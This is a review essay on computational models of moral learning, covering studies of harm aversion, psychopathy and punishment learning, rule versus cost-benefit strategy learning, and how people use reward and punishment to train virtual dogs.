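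In the brain scans, the ventral striatum tracked prediction errors about both the participant's and the stranger's pain, but other regions responded differently depending on who might be shocked. In a cluster in the thalamus and caudate, activity rose when the stranger unexpectedly escaped a shock and fell when the participant unexpectedly escaped one. Part of the anterior cingulate cortex was more active when participants repeated a choice that had spared the stranger than when they abandoned one, and it showed no such difference for choices about their own shocks. The brain evidently registers who is at risk, although we can't tell from these signals why people care about harming others.

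### What the shift towards model-free choice means

In this experiment, "more model-free" meant dropping an option as soon as it had hurt someone. The aversion to pushing a man off a footbridge is supposed to be nearly the opposite, a value built up over years that a single new fact cannot shift. The same update rule can produce both, because a high learning rate lets one outcome change a value sharply, while long experience makes a stored value hard to change. But evidence that people react quickly to a single outcome is not direct evidence that they also learn values that resist change.

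Lockwood and colleagues simulated purely model-free and purely model-based players, and both gave the stranger about the same number of shocks. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment whether people would keep reacting to the last shock when planning ahead would spare the other person more pain.

Model-free learning had mixed links with moral judgment. Participants who more firmly rejected harming one innocent person to help several tended to be more model-free when choosing for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), as the theory of learned aversion to acts predicts. Participants also judged 23 harmful acts that differed in how much suffering they would cause and in how upsetting they would be to perform. Several measures of model-free learning were associated with sensitivity to the victim's suffering, and none was significantly associated with aversion to the act, although the theory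 implies that model-free learners should be especially sensitive to how upsetting an act is. The researchers point out that a model-free learner responds directly to recent outcomes, which may explain the result. They call these analyses exploratory, and with 36 people the true correlations could be much weaker or stronger than the estimates.

Other researchers have since compared learning for oneself and for others using rewards instead of shocks, and their results disagree. In *Prosocial learning* (Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues, 2023), 36 players earned money for themselves or for a partner who sat about a metre away and graded their performance. Model-based control was practically identical in the two conditions. Model-free control differed slightly (p = 0.01), but the researchers discounted this difference because few players relied on model-free control.

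Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, tested 92 adults on a similar task, in which planning earns more points. Participants played for themselves and for an anonymous future participant. The weight on model-based values fell from 0.37 when they played for themselves to 0.24 when they played for the other person, while the weight on model-free values did not change. They also updated their model-free values more slowly for the other person, who ended up with about 6 percent fewer points. The drop in planning was smaller among people who generally give more weight to others' interests. The researchers conclude that people are less willing to make a mental effort for a stranger.

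Both this experiment and the one with shocks found that people relied relatively less on planning when choosing for a stranger, but apparently for different reasons. With rewards, people planned less and learned more slowly, whereas with shocks they planned as much as they did for themselves but reacted more strongly to having caused pain. Reluctance to make an effort fits the reward results better than the shock results. It is also hard to reconcile with the experiments that Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) review in *Modeling Morality in 3-D*, in which people gave up more money to prevent shocks to a stranger than to themselves. A stranger's pain may matter more to people than a stranger's lost earnings. But the tasks also differed in whether planning improved results and in how well participants could picture the other person, so it is not yet clear which difference is responsible.

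### When hurting someone pays

In these tasks participants had nothing to gain from the stranger's pain. Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, added a conflict between earning money and sparing someone pain. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols. One usually brought them a larger sum of money and gave another person a painful shock, while the other usually brought a smaller sum and a mild shock. Each of these results occurred 80 percent of the time, and the researchers drew the money and the shock separately, so a participant sometimes got the larger sum without hurting anyone. Participants saw the shocks as videos of a person's face and had to judge from the expression whether it hurt. They were led to believe that the person was receiving shocks during the experiment,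 but the videos had been recorded beforehand.

Participants' preferences varied widely. Of 79 people tested online, 29 clearly favoured the considerate symbol, 24 clearly favoured the lucrative one, and 26 had no clear preference. Among 27 women tested in the laboratory, the numbers were 13, 3 and 11. Fornari and colleagues suggest that the laboratory group may have been kinder because they believed the shocks were happening live, and because an experimenter was nearby.

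The researchers wanted to know what people store when an action has a good result for them and a bad one for somebody else. Let M be +1 for the larger sum and −1 for the smaller, and let P be −1 for a painful shock and +1 for a mild one. A weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person cares about the money relative to the other person's pain. In the combined-value model, the learner merges the two results at once and keeps a single number for each symbol:

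Q ← Q + α(wM + (1 − w)P − Q)

In the separate-expectations model, the learner keeps one number for money and another for pain, and adds them only when choosing:

Qₘ ← Qₘ + αₘ(wM − Qₘ)

Qₚ ← Qₚ + αₚ((1 − w)P − Qₚ)

A second version of the separate model stores M and P unweighted and applies the weights only when the participant chooses. All three models predict nearly the same behaviour while choices still lead to both money and shocks. Fornari and colleagues therefore let online participants learn for ten trials, told them that either the money or the shocks would stop, and examined their next choice, made before they had seen a new result.

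For example, a participant with w = 0.8 cares mostly about the money. The lucrative symbol's money result averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its pain result averages −0.6. The considerate symbol has the opposite averages. Once the participant has had time to learn these averages, the combined model stores 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the lucrative symbol and −0.36 for the considerate one. The separate model stores 0.48 for the lucrative symbol's money and −0.12 for its pain, which also add up to 0.36. With β = 2 in the softmax function, both models predict that the participant will choose the lucrative symbol 81 percent of the time. The table gives this percentage after the announcement.

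| Model | Money and pain | Money removed | Pain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined value | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Separate, weighted when results arrive | 81% | 38% | 87% |
| Separate, weighted at the choice | 81% | 8% | 92% |

The combined learner chooses as before, because its single stored value doesn't show how much came from money. The separate learners can ignore the part that no longer applies. The learner in the last row has stored the pain results at full strength and stops applying the weights once there is no conflict, so it switches almost completely to the considerate symbol. The learner in the middle row has stored the pain results only faintly, so it moves to a weak preference for the considerate symbol. For someone with w = 0.2, the pattern is reversed, and removing the pain makes the difference.

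Real participants behaved like the middle row. Those who had favoured money strongly preferred the lucrative symbol, but when the money stopped, they chose the considerate one slightly more than half the time. They hardly changed when the shocks stopped. People who had favoured the considerate symbol changed their choices when the shocks stopped, but hardly changed them when the money stopped. In comparison blocks, where the same symbol was better for both people, removing a result caused no similar change, so participants were not just abandoning their choice whenever the result they cared about disappeared.

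This counts against a simple picture of learned harm aversion. The child who keeps quiet in an empty house still follows a stored value, but these participants adjusted as soon as the reason for theirs was gone. To reconcile this with the shock-avoidance experiment, Fornari and colleagues suggest that people may remember what kind of result an action has, yet avoid the effort of tracing a result back through a rare route. Their participants also had only ten trials with each pair of symbols, which is little time to form a habit, and regular questions about money and shocks may have encouraged them to keep the two apart.

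It is less certain than the table suggests that preferences distort the learning itself. The third model's predictions change so much only because it drops the weights when one result disappears. Fornari and colleagues note that if it kept them, it would make almost the same predictions as the second. But they also asked participants how often each symbol led to each result. The difference between considerate participants' estimates for the two symbols was 18 percentage points larger for shocks than for money. For lucrative participants, it was 9 points larger for money than for shocks. People seem to have learned more about the result they cared about, but also something about the other.

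The weight w also predicted behaviour outside the task. Laboratory participants watched a person in pain and could give up some of 6 euros to reduce the next shock. Those with a lower w gave more, while questionnaires on empathy and attitudes to money did not predict donations. A low w could mean that participants care a lot about the other person's pain, or that they value money less when it comes from hurting someone. Fitting the model cannot show which is right, because the two weights must add up to 1. The brain-imaging evidence that Yu and colleagues describe favours the second explanation. People who were especially reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain showed a weaker response in the brain's valuation network to money earned that way, but no stronger response to the pain.

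In Fornari and colleagues' scans, the network that responds to seeing others in pain tracked prediction errors about the shocks to a similar degree whatever a participant's preference. Activity varied with preference later, in a frontal region that handles value. These results don't establish that selfish people register others' pain as well as anyone and simply give it less weight. The researchers scanned 25 people, too few to detect a moderate relationship reliably, and hardly any of them favoured the money.

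### Psychopathy: weak learning or missing concern?

If punishment builds conscience, people who learn poorly from punishment should develop weak consciences. Psychologists have looked for evidence of this in people with psychopathy, who feel little or no remorse. In 1957 David Lykken reported that psychopathic people reacted less than others to a signal that a shock was coming, and were worse at avoiding punished responses. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* describes the explanation that grew out of this work, which is that people who feel little fear form only weak associations between an act and its bad results.

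Pauli and Lockwood (2022), in their review of computational research, *The computational psychiatry of antisocial behaviour and psychopathy*, call punishment learning perhaps the clearest marker that antisocial disorders share. This judgment rests on few experiments, and their results are subtle. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, gave 43 students in one experiment and 55 in another a task in which they had to respond, or hold back, to win rewards and avoid losses. Students with stronger psychopathic traits performed as well as the others. The fitted models showed that these students had a lower learning rate for losses they avoided, but not for losses they suffered. Pauli and Lockwood note that in the second experiment this held only for students with few antisocial traits.

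Pauli and Lockwood describe an experiment by White and colleagues on 10- to 18-year-olds with serious behavioural disorders. Activity in the caudate followed punishment prediction errors more closely in these youths than in healthy youths, and reward prediction errors less closely. A general failure to register punishment would not produce this result.

Studies that use physical pain give the theory more support. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* reports that people with more callous traits learned less from painful punishments and had muted brain responses to them, but learned more from rewards tailored to them. PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits fail to learn from painful outcomes* describes another experiment, in which people with stronger psychopathic traits changed their beliefs after pain but soon returned to their original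 beliefs.

"Weak learning from punishment" can mean that a child learns slowly from each punishment or that punishment hurts the child less. Under the update rule, if a punishment is worth −10, a child with a learning rate of 0.1 values the act at −2.7 after three punishments, compared with −8.75 for a child with a learning rate of 0.5. After twenty punishments the slow learner's value is −8.8, so over an ordinary childhood the slow learner nearly catches up. If the learning rate is normal but the punishment hurts only a fifth as much, the value can never fall below −2, however often adults punish the child. A low learning rate alone therefore doesn't easily explain a conscience that stays weak for life, unless punishments are rare or the rules keep changing. The low-fear theory explains it better, because in that theory the punishment itself has less force.

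The rival explanation is that psychopathic people can learn from punishment well enough but lack concern for others. Barbosa's *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Those high in psychopathy had a larger deficit in affective empathy (sharing others' feelings) than in cognitive empathy (understanding those feelings), at 0.40 and 0.22 standard deviations. Groups defined by antisocial behaviour had the opposite pattern, with deficits of 0.11 in affective empathy and 0.43 in cognitive empathy. The girl who pushes the swing harder after her brother falls would fit the psychopathic profile, since she knows he is hurt and doesn't mind.

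There is also some evidence that psychopathic traits affect learning on other people's behalf. In *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, 152 younger and older adults learned to win rewards for themselves, for another person or for nobody. Participants with stronger callous and manipulative traits learned more slowly for the other person. Pauli and Lockwood add that this link appeared only in the older adults. Because the task involved rewards, a weak response to punishment cannot easily explain the result, but indifference to the other person could.

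The two explanations may overlap. *Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy* reports that people higher in psychopathy felt less pain and had more trouble empathising with other people's pain. If other people's distress teaches children not to hurt them, as James Blair proposed, then a child unmoved by distress lacks both concern for the victim and the punishment that the distress would provide. Scolding could still teach the child which acts lead to trouble, but this would depend on adults noticing them.

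Researchers could distinguish slow learning from a lack of concern by giving the same people a learning task and a set of choices between more money for themselves and less pain for someone else, with the exact amount of pain stated. People who learn slowly but care about others should turn down the money, while people who lack concern should take it. Differences among adults still would not show what happened in childhood. Indifference to others might come first and make parents' disapproval less effective, or years of harsh punishment might weaken a child's response to both punishment and other people's pain.

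## Learning when to follow a rule and when to count costs

The learners described so far attach value to acts, such as shouting, pushing or picking one of two symbols. People can also draw a more general lesson from the same experience. Suppose a nurse breaks a hospital rule to get a patient treated sooner, and the patient recovers. The nurse may learn that this rule is worth breaking, or that weighing costs and benefits works better than following rules. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025), the psychologists Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder propose that people learn both kinds of lesson, because an outcome reinforces both the act and the way the person decided on it.

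Their example is the play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots down a hijacked airliner with 164 people aboard to save 70,000 in a stadium. The audience votes on his guilt, and about 36 percent have voted to convict. If people learned only about acts, they could learn from the play only about shooting down aircraft, but under the new proposal it could also change how they decide whether to tell a white lie.

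The pilot used cost-benefit reasoning, which means choosing the option whose foreseen results look best overall, even if it breaks a moral rule. Maier and colleagues describe a rough version, in which people count those affected by the most obvious results and consider how likely those results are. This reasoning can backfire. The passengers might have been about to overpower the hijacker, in which case obeying orders would have saved everyone. Someone who cares only about consequences may therefore do best by following rules.

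### Two ways to update a strategy

One dilemma in the experiments is set on a sinking ferry in 1987. A man has frozen halfway up a rope ladder, and the people below him will drown unless someone pushes him off, which will probably kill him. Cost-benefit reasoning favours pushing him, but the rule against killing forbids it. Suppose a participant pushes the man, the others escape, and the participant rates the outcome at +60 on a scale from −100 to +100.

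The model-free version of the theory stores one value for cost-benefit reasoning and another for following rules. It updates whichever strategy produced the decision:

Q ← Q + α(m − Q)

Here m is the participant's rating divided by 100, and m − Q is a prediction error about how well the decision turned out morally. If Q starts at 0 and α is 0.5, a rating of 60 raises the value of cost-benefit reasoning to 0 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0) = 0.3. The value of following rules stays at 0 because the participant hasn't tried it.

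The model-based version estimates the chance that each strategy will turn out well. It begins as if the person had already seen a good outcomes and a bad outcomes from each strategy, where a is a number fitted to each person, and then adds the real outcomes to the count:

estimated chance = (a + good outcomes) / (2a + all outcomes)

This is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard Bayesian way to represent an unknown probability. With a = 2, the estimate for cost-benefit reasoning starts at 2/4 = 0.5 and rises to 3/5 = 0.6 after the rescue. For a person with a = 10, it would rise only to 11/21, or about 0.52.

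Both versions use the softmax function to turn these numbers into the probability of relying on cost-benefit reasoning in the next dilemma. The table shows what would follow from three different ratings when β is 2.

| Rating of the outcome | Stored value | Next choice by cost-benefit reasoning | Estimated chance | Next choice by cost-benefit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +60 | 0.30 | 65% | 0.6 | 55% |
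| +5 | 0.025 | 51% | 0.6 | 55% |
| −80 | −0.40 | 31% | 0.4 | 45% |

The model-free learner barely responds to an outcome that was only slightly good, while the model-based learner records only whether the outcome was a success or a failure, not its size. The model-based percentages stay closer to 50 partly because chances range from 0 to 1, while values range from −1 to 1. When the researchers fitted the models to real choices, they estimated β separately for each person.

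The rival theory is that people learn about behaviour, such as whether answering yes to a question like "Do you push the man off the ladder?" tends to work out. Each dilemma ended with a question of this kind, so participants might have learned this way. Maier and colleagues wrote two models of this theory, which use the same equations as the strategy models but credit the outcome to acting or not acting. A later dilemma can distinguish the theories, in which a vet has to decide whether to quit a job that involves experimenting on animals to develop vaccines. Quitting follows the rule against killing animals, while staying could save many more animals than the research harms. After a successful push on the ferry, someone who has learned about strategies leans towards staying in the job, and someone who has learned about acting leans towards quitting.

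Strategy learning has a precedent outside morality. Held and colleagues (2025) trained people on a reward task, and those whose version made planning more useful relied more on planning in a later test.

### Thirteen dilemmas, each with an ending

The four experiments had 2,328 participants in total, nearly all of them from the United Kingdom. Each person worked through 13 dilemmas based on historical events, including whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders and whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. In eight dilemmas, acting was the cost-benefit option, and in the other five it was the option that a rule required. After each decision, participants read what happened next and rated how good or bad it was.

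The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two conditions. In the cost-benefit condition, the cost-benefit option always turned out well overall and the rule option badly. In the rule condition, the reverse was true. On the ferry, participants in the cost-benefit condition saved the other passengers if they pushed the man, and everyone drowned if they refused. In the rule condition, the man's foot caught on the ladder when participants pushed him, the ladder fell with him, and everyone died. If they left him alone, he stumbled off by himself and drowned, and the others climbed to safety.

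This design provides the evidence Ayars asked for, that people with different learning histories judge differently, because participants were randomly assigned their histories. In Experiment 1, the share of people choosing the cost-benefit option in the cost-benefit condition rose from 51.8 percent in the first dilemma to 68.2 percent in the last. In the rule condition it fell from 55.7 to 44.3 percent. Both trends appeared again in Experiment 2.

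Before deciding, participants also rated how morally right each act was, and these ratings changed less than their choices did. The change was statistically significant only in the cost-benefit condition in Experiment 1, and in neither condition in Experiment 2. An analysis of all the experiments together did find an overall effect. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people took the question to be about the act itself, regardless of its outcome. People may also rate acts with their reputation in mind, and following rules is usually better for a person's reputation.

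### From dilemmas to attitudes and donations

If people learn about strategies, the effects should carry over to decisions unrelated to the dilemmas. After the dilemmas, participants filled in a questionnaire on whether it is acceptable to harm some people for a greater good. In the later experiments, they also divided £200 between charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision with real money. One choice was between a charity that promotes human challenge trials, which deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and a charity that funds conventional medical research. The researchers told participants that the trials break the norm against doing harm but probably save more lives.

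The table compares the two conditions. The attitude column gives the difference between them in units of standard deviation. Positive numbers mean that people in the cost-benefit condition were more accepting of harm.

| Experiment | People | Attitude to harm for a greater good | Donations to the cost-benefit charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | 0.56 | — |
| 2 | 380 | 0.42 | £97.70 against £86.73 (p = 0.047) |
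| 3 | 834 | 0.52 | No clear difference (p = 0.061) |

The attitude result is solid, and surprising, because psychologists usually treat scores on this questionnaire as a stable trait. Scores on a second questionnaire, about commitment to moral rules, moved in the expected direction but much less, by 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations in Experiments 2 and 3. The donation results are weak. Both p-values come from one-sided tests planned in advance, and two-sided tests would have doubled them. Experiment 3 had more than twice as many people as Experiment 2 and three donation decisions instead of one, yet it showed no clear effect across the whole sample.

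The theory predicts that only people who learn about strategies will apply what they learned to other situations. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each person's choices in the dilemmas supported the strategy models over the others. Among people whose choices strongly supported the strategy models, the condition affected attitudes and donations in both experiments.

Experiment 4 tested whether participants would apply what they had learned in a different setting. They did the dilemmas in a study listed under the name of a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. They were then invited to an apparently unrelated donation study under the name of a researcher at University College London. The average gap was about two hours, though 23 percent of participants started the second study within ten minutes. Among strategy learners, the condition again affected both questionnaires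 and the donations. This makes it unlikely that participants were just giving the experimenters the answers they seemed to want. Only 2.42 percent said they had taken part in a study by the same people before, and they were excluded.

Selection could bias the analysis of strategy learners, but not the comparisons of whole groups. Random assignment made the two conditions alike at the start, but people's own choices determined how strongly they counted as strategy learners, and far fewer people counted as strategy learners in the rule condition. Those few may have been more attached to rules before the experiment began, in which case they would have given less to the human challenge charity anyway. The attitude results in the table don't depend on this analysis, but the two-hour result does, because Maier and colleagues had planned to test for an effect in Experiment 4 only among strategy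 learners.

They also considered whether participants had merely become more or less willing to risk doing harm. In Experiment 4, people chose which of two groups a firefighter should save, with certain deaths on one side and uncertain deaths on the other. Changes in attitude to risk did not account for the results.

### Why rules were harder to learn

The table shows the percentage of participants whose choices each family of models explained best.

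| Experiment | Condition | Learned about strategies | Learned about acting or not acting | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cost-benefit | 89.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 2 | Rule | 27.9 | 67.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | Cost-benefit | 92.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Rule | 35.8 | 60.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | Cost-benefit | 85.5 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Rule | 41.9 | 53.5 | 4.6 |

Nearly everyone seemed to learn about strategies when cost-benefit choices succeeded, while most people seemed to learn whether to act when rules succeeded. The second group had some reason to, since declining to act turned out well in eight of the 13 dilemmas in the rule condition. But acting turned out well just as often in the cost-benefit condition, where few people learned whether to act.

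Maier and colleagues found no difference in how people had approached the task. People who took the dilemmas seriously, found the outcomes plausible or reacted to them emotionally tended to show more strategy learning, but none of these factors explained the gap between the conditions. Participants also did not start with a preference for rules, since about half chose each option in the first dilemma.

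Their explanation is that cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas there are many rules. Every success in the cost-benefit condition reinforced that strategy. In the rule condition, one dilemma might reward a refusal to kill and the next a refusal to commit fraud. A participant who learned "do not kill" had learned a correct rule, but it didn't help them decide about fraud. The researchers suggest testing this explanation by using the same rule in every dilemma.

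The explanation is plausible, and it makes the labels in the table less certain. None of the models represented learning about one rule at a time, so people who learned that way had to be classified under another model. Some of the 67.3 percent may have learned about particular rules and been classified under a model of acting and not acting only because it fit their choices better than the other models did.

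Maier and colleagues also conclude from the last column that at most about 5 percent of people are strictly deontological, meaning they would keep following moral rules after a run of bad results. The data do not support so strong a claim. In Experiment 1, almost a third of those in the cost-benefit condition still chose the rule in the last dilemma. A learning model can also be the best fit for someone who changed only a little. And a participant who became more willing to buy stolen records might still refuse to push a man off a ladder, whatever had happened before.

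### Looking for stored values

In all three experiments with model fits, most of the strategy learners appeared to be model-based. The model-free version of strategy learning was the best fit for at most about 10 percent of participants in any experiment. Experiment 2 also tested the two kinds of learning more directly. To test for model-based learning, researchers asked participants how likely acting and not acting were to end well in new dilemmas. Participants in the cost-benefit condition were more optimistic about acts that broke a rule for a greater benefit, while those in the rule condition were more optimistic about acts that followed a rule.

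To look for model-free learning, they adapted the pretend-harm experiments of Cushman and colleagues. Participants imagined being an actor who pulls the trigger of a prop gun in another actor's face, then rated how upset they felt. If participants in the rule condition had learned to attach a negative value to breaking rules, they should have been more upset than those in the other condition. Ratings hardly differed between the two conditions (0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.27).

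This null result is weak evidence about whether people store values for strategies. Someone could come to trust rules without feeling any worse about firing a prop gun, which breaks no rule. Aversion to firing at a face also presumably comes from years of experience, so 13 written dilemmas are unlikely to change it much. The evidence for model-based learning is inconclusive too. As Maier and colleagues point out, a person who had simply come to dislike breaking rules might justify the dislike, when asked, by predicting bad results. The models also differed in more than one way, since the model-free one learned from the size of each rating and the model-based one only from whether the rating was good or bad. The researchers say their experiments were not designed to settle the question.

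### One dilemma, 125 times

Several of the same researchers, with Fiery Cushman, then designed an experiment that could separate the two kinds of learning. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) adapted the two-step method that Lockwood and colleagues had used with electric shocks. They analysed the choices of 130 people, each of whom faced one dilemma 125 times.

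A runaway wagon full of pathogens and explosives is approaching a junction, and a railway employee has to send it left or right. The left track leads to a reservoir, where an explosion would infect about 100 people with a disease that would kill about two of them. The right track is closed, and a colleague working there would probably die. The rules against killing and against ignoring closure signs favour the reservoir, and cost-benefit reasoning favours the closed track. Unlike in the classic trolley case, the employee can't choose to do nothing.

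A faulty computer sent the wagon the wrong way 30 percent of the time. Wherever it went, the outcome could still be good, because the wagon might stay intact or the colleague might escape, and the chances of a good outcome drifted over the session. As with the shocks, only a model-based learner considers whether an outcome came by the rare route, in this case through a computer error. The table shows how often participants repeated their previous choice.

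| Where the wagon went | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen track | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| The other track | 88.6% | 88.7% |

When the computer worked, both kinds of learning favoured repeating a success, and participants repeated successes slightly more often than failures. When it failed, the two kinds of learning had opposite effects, which seem to have cancelled out. A purely model-free group would have repeated successes more often than failures in both cases, while a purely model-based group would have repeated them less often when the computer failed. The fitted models also indicate that people used a mixture, with an average weight of 45 percent on model-based learning. The effects are small, though, as people repeated their choice almost nine times in ten whatever happened.

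Mixed results like this one can be misleading, because people who plan but misunderstand the task can look like partly model-free learners, as Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) showed in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that the signs of model-free learning vanished when the same researchers explained the task through a story with causes and effects. The wagon task already had a story, 30 practice trials and comprehension questions, and the signs of model-free learning remained. Simple confusion is therefore a less likely explanation, although 17 percent of those who passed the questions needed a second attempt.

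Conversely, a purely model-free learner can appear to plan if one destination stays safer than the other for long enough, as Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) explain in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*. They recommend simulating both kinds of learner before interpreting such an experiment. Tahmasebi and colleagues simulated their model with different mixtures of the two. The model produced the expected patterns, and they were able to recover the mixture they had put in.

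It is less clear what participants learned about in the wagon task. The dilemma was the same every time, so using cost-benefit reasoning always meant sending the wagon to the right and pressing the J key. Tahmasebi and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out learning about behaviour alone. The 13 dilemmas therefore give good evidence that people learn about strategies but are a poor test of whether they store values for them. The wagon task tests for stored values well but gives weaker evidence that people learn about strategies. Both results could be right, since repeating a single choice 125 times gives a stored value many chances to form, whereas 13 different stories give people more reason to think about why things turned out as they did.

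### How much one outcome should teach

The experimenters wrote all the endings, and the crucial event in the rule condition of the ferry scenario was a foot caught in a ladder, which nobody deciding whether to push could have foreseen. People still tend to judge decisions by such accidents. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants about choices made by doctors, patients and gamblers and how they turned out, then asked them to rate the thinking behind each choice. Participants rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well, although they knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known. The original experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the same bias.

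Learning from unforeseen results can be reasonable, however. If plans to break rules keep failing for reasons the planner overlooked, that is evidence that the planner tends to overlook things. But a single case is weak evidence. Suppose a sound strategy turns out well 70 percent of the time and a poor one 50 percent, and a person initially thinks a strategy is equally likely to be sound or poor. One success raises the probability that it is sound to only 58 percent. Thirteen successes in a row raise it to almost 99 percent, so participants who kept trying cost-benefit reasoning in the cost-benefit condition had good reason to rely on it there. They had much less reason to let invented endings change how they divided £200 between real charities.

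In Experiment 4, 83 percent of participants found the outcomes plausible and 67 percent said the task was informative about the real world. Maier and colleagues compare the task to how children and adults learn from fiction, where breaking a rule for a good cause ends happily in *Robin Hood* and tragically in *Les Misérables*. The comparison makes the experiment seem more realistic, but it also suggests that an author can teach people either to follow rules or to break them for a good cause by choosing the ending.

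Maier and colleagues don't claim that either strategy works better in real life, and they doubt that the answer is the same in every area. They are optimistic that people can learn to make decisions that do more good if they receive frequent, prompt and accurate feedback and judge the results impartially. The models use each participant's own ratings of outcomes, not an independent standard of what makes an outcome good.

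The researchers made one strategy succeed every time because participants needed a strong signal to learn from only 13 dilemmas. They cite early results suggesting that people also learn when a strategy works 70 percent of the time, and add that occasional failures might make the learning last longer, as they do in animal conditioning. They say that stronger conclusions about how long the learning lasts would need a delay of more than two hours.

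Feedback can quickly teach people a rule for choosing between equal options without overriding their concern for the number of lives saved. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, asked people which of two equally large groups of hostages to save. Pictures showed the groups as silhouettes inside the spots of two dice, and the computer marked each choice correct or incorrect according to an arbitrary rule, such as saving the group on the die with more spots. People learned the rule within 30 trials and kept following it when the feedback stopped. But in a second experiment, when the rule would have saved the smaller group, they preferred to save the larger one.

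Outside the laboratory, a single decision can help some people and hurt others, and people are seldom told whether the outcome was good overall. Spiteri, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Selective attention can bias prosocial learning from consequences*, found that people who attended to how their past decisions had affected distant strangers later favoured their own group less. Attending to the effects on a close group could have the opposite result. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, propose that people learn how much each person's welfare should count by seeing whether taking it into account turns out better or worse than expected. So far they have tested this only in simulations, where agents who traded in markets that rewarded cooperation learned to give strangers' welfare more weight.

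People often never see the consequences of their choices, or see them only years later, and other people's opinions may then matter more. In *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection* (2025), Calcott and Cushman told people how others had judged moral dilemmas. The persistence of the resulting changes fitted better with a model in which other people's judgments alter a person's own moral values than with one in which they affect only the choice at hand.

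## Praise and blame: incentive or information?

Praise and blame usually inform and motivate at once. A parent's frown is unpleasant, and the child also learns from it what the parent wants. A learner can treat a sanction, which is any reward or punishment that people give in response to conduct, as a payoff to maximize or as a message about how somebody wants the learner to behave. Calcott and Cushman's participants changed their views after learning how other people had judged a dilemma, even though those people could neither reward nor punish them.

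A single choice can't show whether a learner treats praise and blame as incentives or as information. A child who gets a sweet for using the toilet will probably use it again either way. The difference appears when a learner can undo a step and then repeat it. Suppose an owner wants her dog to stay on a garden path. She gives it a treat worth +1 whenever it steps onto the path and a scolding worth −0.5 whenever it steps off, and does nothing while it stays put.

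A dog that maximises payoffs gets 0 for staying on the path but −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 for stepping off and back on, so it will keep stepping off and on forever. Impatience makes little difference. If the dog values a reward one step away at 90 percent of an immediate one, the round trip is still worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4. To stop it, the owner would have to make the scolding worse than −0.9.

A dog that treats rewards and punishments as messages tries to work out what its owner is teaching. Suppose the dog starts out thinking it equally likely that she wants it on the path or off it, and assumes that she gives the right feedback 90 percent of the time. After one treat for stepping on the path, the dog puts the probability that she wants it there at 90 percent. After one scolding for stepping off, that rises to almost 99 percent, and the dog stays on the path. In this simple version, the dog would learn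 nothing more from a bigger treat.

Computer scientists call the loop a positive reward cycle. Model-free and model-based learners can both fall into it, because both try to maximise reward and differ only in how they do so.

### How people train a virtual dog

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used these loops in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* to find out what people expect of a learner. Teachers who think of sanctions as payoffs should avoid creating loops, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, but those who think of sanctions as messages have no reason to do either.

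In the first experiment, 39 people trained cartoon dogs on a grid of nine squares. A path led up one side and along the top to a house, and the other four squares were garden. Participants had to teach the dogs to reach the house without entering the garden. Each participant saw 24 different dogs take one step each, and after each step chose feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, no response and praise to a few treats. Participants also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback to none. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and two praises than no feedback.

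Thirty-six of the 39 participants created at least one loop. The researchers counted a route through the garden as a loop only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would like the feedback overall. The longest loop took the dog three steps towards the house, two through the garden and one back to the start. With each step scored from −1 to +1, participants gave this loop an average total of +1.20. A dog that wanted only treats and praise would have kept repeating the loop and never gone indoors.

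Participants might have been mixing two kinds of feedback, because praise and scolding are ordinary ways to communicate, while shocks and biscuits are standard tools of conditioning. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could use only physical feedback and half only verbal feedback. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference.

| Feedback available | People | Created a loop |
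|---|---|---|
| Shock, scolding, praise, treats | 39 | 36 |
| Shock, tap, rub, biscuit | 40 | 36 |
| Harsh scolding, scolding, praise, strong praise | 40 | 35 |

In these experiments a different dog took each step, so nobody saw a loop happen. In later experiments, people trained a single dog over time. Some of these dogs ran standard reinforcement-learning programs and went back along the path to collect more rewards, and people kept rewarding the steps that the dogs were exploiting.

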